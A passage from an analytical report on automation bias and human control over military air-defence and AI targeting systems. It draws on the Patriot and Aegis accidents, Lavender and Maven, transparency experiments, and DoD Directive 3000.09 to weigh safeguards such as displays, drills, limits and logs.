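After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in Iraq. According to Hawley, the track was false and came from radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries would fire automatically at ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's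 seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain why the jet had looked like a much faster missile.

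In Hawley's version, the officer failed to predict the effect of the order and so lost control of the launch, whereas in Central Command's version, the officers meant to fire but were wrong about the target. Hawley's account is more informative because Hawley had read documents from the boards of inquiry and explains how the launch happened, although the account appeared 14 years after the event.

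Under either account, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery reports a false missile on one track in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will report the same false missile on one track in a million. If the same interference causes both errors, both will report it on one track in 1,000, and the second report adds no evidence to the first.

An Army board recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The standby rule was a reasonable precaution, but it had turned a routine preparatory order into a command to fire. It may also have prevented other mistaken launches in the days before, but investigators can't count those by studying the one that happened.

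### Two errors in eleven shots

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two were friendly aircraft. Hawley calls this 18% rate unacceptable. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25% by counting a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody died in that incident. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

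A Defense Science Board task force (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The task force counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The two verdicts are consistent because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. Even at that low rate, nearly a fifth of its shots were at friendly aircraft. With nine enemy missiles to hit, keeping such shots below 1% of the total would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties.

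The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls: transponders that performed very poorly, weak links between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly jets. The transponder problem had already appeared in many training exercises. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the findings validated that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the board wanted the design changed to give operators more control.

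The US Air Force responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against one, and the absence of further accidents does not show that it was safe.

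### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can do much the same things as the US Army's Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode covers the whole task | Crews can switch on three functions separately or together |
| Firing without approval | Possible, and a person can halt it | Possible, and a person can halt it |
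| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Message of the training | Trust the system | Expect equipment to fail |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured decisions by the machine while the Navy's favoured decisions by people, but they do not claim that the Navy's way was safe. A 1991 Navy manual warned sailors that identification equipment might be faulty and told them to get more aircraft to look at a silent contact. If time was short, however, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a crew following that rule could also have shot down the Tornado.

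The Navy had a worse accident on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, adds that the Navy had loosened its rules on opening fire after an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors aboard USS Stark the year before.

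The official investigation found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. It recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. But the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacker might, and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

*Machine Failing* gives several explanations for the mistake. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of this. The crew may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

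A stranger possibility is that Aegis replaced the airliner's original track number, 4474, with one assigned by another ship and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

The Vincennes crew misunderstood the situation even though their data were largely right. If the track number did change, they also misunderstood which aircraft the data described. They had formal control, since they had minutes to act and Aegis fired only because people decided that it should. The Defense Science Board recommended more human involvement for Patriot, but the Vincennes already had plenty of it.

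Investigators at first blamed human error and stress. *Machine Failing* points out that the 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never to the company that built Aegis. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that blaming human error draws attention away from the automation. That criticism is fair, but the accident cannot show that a better display would have saved the airliner, because a crew expecting an attack might have misread that too.

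A more recent accident makes the contrast between the services even less clear. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and shot it down as it came in to land on a carrier. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what Navy investigators found. The sailors on watch did not know the ship's identification system was not working, much as the Tornado's crew had not known their transponder was not transmitting. The ship's data link had been failing for weeks, and sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

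Understanding failed first on the Gettysburg, and control failed when the calls to stop had no effect. The investigators held the captain responsible and judged the decision to fire wrong, given all the information available. They also found faults unrelated to automation. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and it took no part in planning the previous day's air strikes. This makes it hard to say how much Aegis contributed to the accident.

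### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Investigators of air-defence accidents can use recorded tracks and wreckage, but outsiders have no comparable evidence on Israel's use of Lavender, software that scores and ranks people as possible targets. The main account is an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, summarises the report and the Israeli military's reply.

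The officers described heavy reliance on lists the software produced and said reviews took about 20 seconds per person. The disputed figures also include 37,000 people listed and an error rate of 10%. The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and dismissed the reported figures as baseless.

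The two sides agree that people approved the targets but disagree about how much work those people did. Calling Lavender a database does not settle that disagreement, because a database that ranks people can still determine whom an analyst considers. If the reported figures are right, 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there, and reviewing every name once at the reported pace would have taken about 206 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each name would have taken about 12,300 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for 100 analysts. An army at war could have found those analysts, so on these figures the short reviews would have reflected a choice to work quickly more than a shortage of staff.

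If the officers' account is accurate, control failed because the reviewers had the authority to reject a name but too little time to find a reason to. Understanding may also have failed, if they treated a score as equivalent to an analyst's finding. The Cove draws that conclusion and calls the 20-second approvals a cognitive failure. The interviews cannot establish that understanding failed, because an officer under orders to hurry may approve names without trusting the software.

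Nobody outside the Israeli military can check the approval rates, or compare the wrongful strikes with those that analysts would have proposed without Lavender. Six officers' accounts can show that a practice existed, but not how common it was.

### Twenty people for two thousand

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, is better documented, but mostly by people who favor expanding its use. It gathers sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, the positions of friendly units and other data into one continuously updated store. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how such software might show an artillery officer the likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to attack them. It can also format and send the resulting orders, which saves staff from typing the same information into several systems.

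The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

The staffing figure measures labour, not accuracy. It also compares two periods almost 20 years apart, during which communications and sensors improved. In a hypothetical example where 1,000 possible targets arrive each day and everyone works an eight-hour shift, a staff of 2,000 has 16 hours of labour for each target, and a staff of 20 has less than ten minutes. The ratio of 20 to 2,000 does not show whether the missing hours all went on retyping coordinates and telephoning other headquarters, in which case the force has lost nothing, or whether some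 went on checks, such as noticing that a building had changed hands.

Evidence of Maven's use in the 2026 war with Iran, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury, comes from press reports and statements from US Central Command. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite media reports that Maven was key to the fast pace of targeting. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, wrote that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That promise concerns who has authority, and does not establish whether the people making the decisions understood the software's output, could predict its mistakes or had time to reject it.

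### The school in Minab

A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab during the war made these questions urgent. Military Times, a US news outlet, has linked the strike to the Pentagon's growing use of AI in targeting. But evidence that the strike happened does not establish its cause, and neither establishes that AI played a role. Maven was reportedly used in the campaign, but that does not show that it proposed the school as a target or that an officer relied on a faulty recommendation.

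The kind of building that was hit also does not show that Maven was responsible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that a US air strike hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both happened before the Army first tried Maven, so terrible targeting errors can happen without it.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Military Times reported (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments and the Patriot accidents support that warning. But the warning concerns AI-enabled decisions in general and does not establish what caused the strike on the school.

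To establish AI's role, investigators would need to find out from the records who or what first proposed the target, how old the information was, what the screen showed, and how long each person spent on the decision. The failure would be one of understanding if an officer accepted an old entry without realising its age, of prediction if the software mislabelled the building in a way its users had not foreseen, and of control if somebody spotted the error but could not stop the weapon. The records might also show that people chose the target from an outdated file without any help from AI, in which case blaming the software would leave the real fault uncorrected.

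### Mistakes that people caught

All these cases became known because something went wrong or somebody wanted to publicise a success. The table shows which outcomes are likely to leave a public record when air-defence software labels a track hostile or friendly.

| | The crew follows the software | The crew overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| The software is right | An interception or a safe landing, which draws little scrutiny | A missile gets through or a friendly jet goes down, and an inquiry follows |
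| The software is wrong | A friendly jet goes down or a missile gets through, and an inquiry follows | The crew prevents an accident, perhaps without any public record |

Measuring how often crews catch the software's mistakes requires counts of both outcomes in the bottom row, the wrong labels crews accepted and the wrong labels they rejected. Two wrong labels led to shootdowns in 2003. If Patriot crews rejected 98 others, they caught 98% of the errors, and if they rejected none, they caught none. The published inquiries are consistent with either possibility. Hawley mentions several reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but these are anecdotes, and nobody has published a count.

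The number of weapons in service is not enough to work out how often they fail. *Meaning-less Human Control* cites estimates that manufacturers have sold 850 Phalanx guns, 300 Crotale systems and 63 Goalkeepers, all short-range defences that can track and target automatically. Few have featured in public inquiries, but that could mean that they are safe, that they seldom fire or that their owners do not disclose failures.

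Secrecy and institutional interests distort the record further. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. *Machine Failing* notes that military operators usually staff the boards that investigate accidents and tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. Successes with decision-support software sometimes become public. In 2021 the US Air Force used planning software to schedule flights out of Kabul during an evacuation of more than 120,000 people. When the volume of flights overwhelmed the program, its developers fixed it within 12 hours. Studies are much less likely to include an officer who rejects a bad recommendation during routine operations. Even the near miss in the Red Sea is public because the Navy was already investigating the jet that its first missile had hit.

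## Design, training and limits that preserve human control

A better display, different training or tighter software criteria might have stopped the Patriot crew from firing at the Tornado. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What a display should show

In 2014, Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed that a display should give operators situation awareness of the machine itself. Their agent transparency model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to agents, meaning software or robots that can act with some independence.

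| Level | What the display shows | For one track in the air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current goal, state and proposed action | Track 7 is a missile; interceptor 2 is ready to launch |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The track is low and fast, and its transponder does not reply |
| 3 | The projected outcome and how uncertain it is | Impact on the fuel store in 70 seconds; a damaged jet could look the same |

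*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three out of eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence made the recommendation wrong. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, reports the results.

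| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants chose correctly in about 68% of missions when shown only the plan, hardly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They reached 86% with the fullest display, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

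The explanations in this experiment were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A battery crew could not count on accurate explanations, because if the radar misreads a track's speed, both the label and the reason shown on the screen will be wrong.

Other early experiments were less encouraging about giving operators more information. In one that Bhaskara reviews, software recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog on the road, but the benefit disappeared when it also stated how old the fog report was. Chen and her colleagues had suggested that operators short of time might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, but Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this.

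### Confidence ratings

Software could also show how confident it is in its advice. Monica Tatasciore's group, which ran the submarine simulations described earlier, tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). In 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed which conditions, such as rain, the software had considered and how they changed its scores. About half of the students also saw a confidence rating. "Highly confident" meant that the software was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

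The software's confidence ratings made no overall difference. Students who saw them accepted 89% of good recommendations and rejected 72% of bad ones, compared with 88% and 73% for students who did not. Those who saw the ratings did pay attention to them, rejecting 74% of bad recommendations when the software was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. Their greater caution when confidence was lower and greater trust when it was higher roughly cancelled out.

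An experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had found that confidence ratings reduced pilots' automation bias in decisions about ice on an aircraft. The results probably differed because low-confidence advice in the pilots' experiment was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot did well by always rejecting it. When advice is right 60% of the time, a person does better to follow it than to reverse it, unless they have evidence of a mistake. Before adding a rating to the battery's display, its designer should therefore find out how often labels with each rating are correct, especially for damaged jets.

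### Explanations that persuade without informing

With the fuller display, the students made about four more correct decisions per 100 missions, nearly all by accepting good advice. They accepted 91% of good recommendations with it and 86% without it, but their rejection of bad ones hardly changed (73% and 72%), even though the evidence of a mistake was often on the screen. For example, if the software had failed to account for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

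Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used a similar task and again found that people were more accurate but also more inclined to agree with the automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a 2021 experiment in which people who saw more explanation rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. An evaluation of a display therefore has to count the bad recommendations that people reject, which the comparison of approval rates among Israeli personnel did not do.

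Mercado's participants may have rejected so much more bad advice when the display showed uncertainty because it specified what was uncertain, for instance that nobody knew how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. That gives an operator something to check, whereas "somewhat confident" does not. This is a guess, since the experiments differed in many other ways, but a battery's designer could easily test it by comparing "confidence: medium" with "transponder silent, and two jets reported damage tonight".

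Showing operators the raw data is another way to expose an automated system's mistakes. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments in which 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft towards another. Half of the participants had an extra display of the aircraft's heights, which the normal radar picture shows poorly. Those participants handled this first failure much better than the others and knew more about the traffic, and their routine performance did not suffer.

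This is the closest experimental support for showing speed, height and course beside the battery's labels, but it covers only cases where the extra display shows what is wrong with the advice, as it did in the experiment. Speed and course would not help a crew whose software had confused two tracks, as may have happened on the Vincennes.

### The cost of a crowded screen

Tests with professional pilots show that explanations can have drawbacks. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) gave 24 US Army aviators four tasks to do at once: steering, managing fuel, answering radio calls and watching warning lights. When the workload moved outside a set range, software either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. In half the sessions, the display showed what the software was doing and why.

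The explanations increased the pilots' workload and made them worse at combining the tasks. Vogl and colleagues also report that situation awareness fell, but this finding is less certain because their report is inconsistent. In the discussion, they write that the plain display helped pilots anticipate what would happen next, but in a table they attribute this benefit to the display with explanations. They did not measure whether pilots caught bad advice, so their results do not contradict those from the uncrewed-vehicle experiments.

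The students had up to 25 seconds to make a single decision, which resembles work in a planning cell. A battery crew's work in a raid is more like the pilots'. Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display with explanations on request, but it is unclear how much the option to request them would help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that letting operators choose how much the display explained made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

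The pilots benefited more clearly from having a say in the handover. When the software suggested taking over a task and waited for their agreement, they understood the situation better than when it took over unasked. They also spent less time checking the tasks they had handed over. But asking for agreement gives an overloaded pilot one more thing to do, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond.

### Judging first and checking twice

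A procedure can protect someone's judgment without any change to the software. For example, an analyst can be required to record what a building appears to be before seeing the software's label, so that the analyst at least looks at the building first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021, in an experiment about choosing food, that designs like this that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a military that adopts one should expect its staff to look for ways around it.

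Making a judgment before receiving advice does not always prevent errors. Everyone in the nine-country aircraft survey did this, and some still switched to a wrong answer. Judging first also takes time, which the battery does not have when ten tracks arrive together, so it suits planned strikes better.

Another approach is to design software that gives operators reasons to doubt its recommendations. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose "reflection machines", which prompt operators to question their own reasoning, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a recommendation. Before a launch, for example, the battery might display the best evidence that the tracked aircraft is friendly. They defend such prompts on moral grounds, because operators have a duty to exercise judgment. An experiment would be needed to test whether the prompts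 prevent friendly aircraft from being shot down. Operators would soon get used to dismissing a warning that appeared before every launch.

A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. In the earlier example, software produced 99 wrong flags and a reviewer approved 40% of them, or about 40. If a second reviewer works independently and both must approve, they approve about 16 wrong flags. They also approve fewer real targets, 77 instead of 86, and the work nearly doubles. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and always agrees, all 40 wrong flags are still approved.

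Real pairs may be closer to the pessimistic case. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events that the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions but did not reduce the number of events they missed. A targeting cell can at least hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second and give the second reviewer a source that the software did not use.

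Superiors can undo any of these procedures by demanding faster approvals. Kahn and colleagues therefore treat automation bias as a problem of organisation as well as of users and technical design. A headquarters that requires two independent reviews must also reduce the number of targets it expects each day or find more reviewers.

### Practising by hand, and practising failure

Alternating between manual and automated work maintains people's skills and may keep them watchful. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported in 1996 that people who briefly did an automated task by hand were better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. The battery's crew could identify tracks by hand for part of each quiet shift, but they would be slower during that time, and a surprise attack might come then. The crew would also need a simulator to practise sorting ten tracks in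 100 seconds, because quiet shifts don't provide that practice.

Training can also include deliberate automation failures. Wickens notes that people respond worst to the first failure because it is completely unexpected, so it is better for that failure to happen in a drill. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that those who met rare automation failures in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly. The researchers cautioned that such training might not be enough to prevent complacency.

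Drills cannot reproduce the real rate of failure. If a battery's software mislabels one track in 1,000 and a drill contains 20 tracks, a crew would need about 50 drills to see one wrong label. An instructor who puts a wrong label in every drill makes the software look 50 times worse than it is, and the crew may start rejecting good labels. It is safer to teach the crew which tracks the software gets wrong, such as slow jets with silent transponders, and to tell them that the drill exaggerates how often these errors happen.

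Forces could also insert fake cases into ordinary work, as airport scanners mix fake images of weapons with images of real bags. This would be reasonable for analysts who review recorded imagery but reckless in a live air-defence battery, where an operator who suspected a test might ignore a real missile.

### Limits on target, place, time and number

Limits set in advance restrict what a mistake can do even if nobody notices it, whereas better displays and drills still rely on somebody noticing. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC group the available controls into three kinds: restrictions on the weapon's use, which cover the type of target, the area and the duration; control of its surroundings, which includes keeping civilians out while the weapon is active; and supervision by people who can intervene.

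A hypothetical example shows how much a weapon's patrol area and duration affect the risk to civilians. A loitering weapon attacks military trucks but mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a military one. Two roads each carry six civilian trucks an hour. If the weapon patrols both roads for five hours, it encounters 60 civilian trucks and has a 45% chance of attacking at least one. If its commander restricts it to one road for half an hour, it encounters three, and the chance falls to 3% with no change to the software.

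The restriction also removes most of the weapon's chances to find the enemy. This matters little if the commander already knows when a convoy will pass, but it is a serious drawback if the commander hoped the weapon would find one. Limits therefore work best for a force with good intelligence, and a badly informed commander will be tempted to loosen them.

A restriction on target type relies on the same recognition software whose mistakes it is meant to contain. It also leaves more to the machine as the description of the target gets vaguer, so a commander who authorises attacks on "threats" has limited very little. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision that people made at launch, with a naval mine that explodes at a preset acoustic signature and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They see no clear boundary between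 carrying out a decision and making one.

A time limit requires only a clock, so it works even if the weapon's target recognition fails completely. An area limit depends on navigation, which the enemy may jam. A designer can make the weapon stop attacking when it cannot determine its position, but the enemy can then protect a convoy by jamming navigation.

A cap on automatic engagements limits repeated errors, such as those caused by a software fault that affects every jet of one type, but it cannot prevent the first one. If the battery must wait for a person's approval after two automatic launches, the fault can cause it to shoot down at most two jets before a person is involved. An enemy could exploit the cap by sending two cheap decoys ahead of its missiles, which would force the crew to approve the remaining launches by hand. The cap should therefore be high enough to allow for a few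 decoys, and the crew should rehearse switching to manual approval.

A limit also has to hold when people make changes under pressure. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, one order to ready the launchers was enough to allow automatic fire. The battery's software could instead require a separate command to allow automatic launches, and display the command's effect before accepting it.

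### Advance control directives

Some machines act too fast for people to follow or too slowly to hold their attention. An uncrewed submarine, for example, may cross deep ocean at a few knots for weeks before it has anything to report. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders decide in advance what such machines may do and record the decision in an "advance control directive". She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

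Commanders would first work with the system in development, trials and simulations. Simulations can run faster or slower than the real system, so commanders could slow down a missile defence to examine each decision, or run through weeks of a submarine's operation in an afternoon. For a swarm of drones, they could study how the results vary over many runs. They would then authorise particular actions in an explicit written agreement, which investigators could compare with the machine's behaviour after an incident.

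A directive could allow the battery to fire automatically for the ten minutes described earlier, while every friendly jet is on the ground. The permission would end as soon as a jet took off or a pilot asked to land, and the directive would name the officer who accepted the remaining risk. This is more demanding than a list of limits because the officer must have seen in simulation what the permission leads to.

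Devitt offers this as a method and does not specify what a directive must contain or forbid. She concedes that an agreement may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and does not settle whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns. If they cannot, a commander who signs in good faith may be accepting responsibility for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

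The chapter also reports the ICRC's position, which is harder to satisfy. The ICRC calls for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, so an agreement made beforehand would not be enough by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues' point about control in advance also applies to such an agreement, because the earlier people decide, the less accurate their information is.

The medical comparison has weaknesses. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive endangers other people, who have not consented. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a patient's wishes when circumstances change, but a weapon without a radio link will apply its instructions as written, even if a diverted airliner enters the area. Directives can still be useful, but these objections favour short permissions that expire automatically over standing ones.

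### From the design office to the incident log

Control over a weapon also depends on people who are not present when it fires. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among developers, commanders and operators, and argues that operators may have the least. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. If lawyers join only at the end of development, technical staff will already have settled questions such as which errors are acceptable.

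Commanders should also take part early in the design, because they know things that a developer may not, such as how often headquarters moves the return corridor. If a commander mentions this in the first month, developers can add a warning for out-of-date corridors with little work. Designers should consult several commanders, and operators too, because a system built around one commander's habits may not suit the next.

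Just Security also makes commanders responsible for overseeing updates and testing deployed systems, with a new legal review if a system changes substantially. A useful retest for the battery would run the old and new software on the same recordings and list every label that differs. Suppose the update corrects 60 mistakes on 5,000 recorded tracks and introduces 15. Overall accuracy has improved, but if all 15 new mistakes involve damaged jets, the crew needs to know before the next raid. This comparison misses conditions that nobody recorded. It also delays urgent fixes, so a force might install an urgent update at once but require approval for every launch until the retest is complete.

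After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what people knew as well as what the machine did. The battery's log should record the sensor data, the software version, the mode and limits in force, what each screen showed, and when each person acted. If it stored only "launch recommended" and "launch approved", investigators couldn't tell whether the commander had any evidence against the machine's label for the target.

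Logs should cover ordinary days too. They would make it possible to count how many wrong labels crews rejected, a figure missing from the Patriot record. Establishing afterwards which labels were wrong takes staff time. Detailed logs are also valuable to an enemy who captures them, and officers who fear punishment may turn to channels that leave no record.

*Meaningful Human Command* suggests logbooks that condense uneventful hours and highlight change or ambiguity. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat made by the Australian company Ocius, similarly operates by itself until something such as a collision risk requires a remote operator. Such logbooks would help supervisors, but investigators would still need the full record because the software may have classed an important period as uneventful.

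| Measure | Loss it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data beside the advice | Situation awareness | Good: people with air traffic control experience handled the first failure much better |
| Reasons and projected outcomes | Understanding | Mixed: more accurate decisions in several experiments, but more agreement with the software and a higher workload for busy pilots |
| Confidence ratings | Predictability | Weak: no overall benefit for students, some for pilots when low ratings usually meant errors |
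| Handover by agreement | Situation awareness | Moderate: one experiment with 24 army aviators |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Automation bias | Moderate: an experiment on civilian decisions |
| A second reviewer | Automation bias | Weak: crews did no better than individuals in a flight simulation |
| Periods of manual work | Situation awareness and skill | Moderate: laboratory evidence of better monitoring afterwards |
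| Practice with failures | Automation bias | Moderate: more checking in one small experiment |
| Limits on target, place, time and number | Predictability and control | Good in principle, since less exposure means fewer chances of error; little measurement in the field |
| Advance control directives | Control when people cannot act in time | Untested proposal |
| Commanders and lawyers in design | Understanding and control | Expert argument only |
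| Retesting after updates | Predictability | Good for recorded conditions, none for new ones |
| Full logs | Understanding after the event | Indirect: gaps in past records have left inquiries unable to settle causes or count near misses |

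## What governments and alliances require

Armed forces choose many of these safeguards themselves, within rules that governments and alliances set. Much of the vocabulary of public debate, including the term "autonomous weapon system", comes from the US rules.

### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

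| Category | Definition | The air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Launches when the commander approves |
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Fires with nobody able to step in |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (a type of autonomous weapon) | The same, but operators can step in and end an engagement | Fires unless the commander vetoes the launch |

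The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. A battery is semi-autonomous if its commander must approve each launch, even if the commander approves by reflex.

The definition of operator supervision requires that people be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When two damaged jets clear the ridge together, the commander has time to veto only one launch, so the battery arguably no longer meets the definition. The directive does not settle this, because it does not specify how many seconds an operator must have to intervene or how many deaths are unacceptable.

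Commanders and operators of weapons in any of these categories must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the circumstances.

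The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in it. The same is true of the 2023 text.

### Testing, review and exemptions

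The directive sets more specific requirements for machines than for human judgment. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This last requirement addresses the kind of confusion Hawley blames for the second Patriot shootdown.

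Testers must also check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive requires "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but sets no maximum failure rate. It specifies that "acceptable" does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. No weapon could meet a standard of zero failures, so the directive has to allow for some. But without a stated maximum, one official could accept 300 trials without a failure while another could insist on 30,000.

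Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check the provision for human judgment, the limits on time and area, the risks to people and things that are not targets, the testing and the legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review.

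Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

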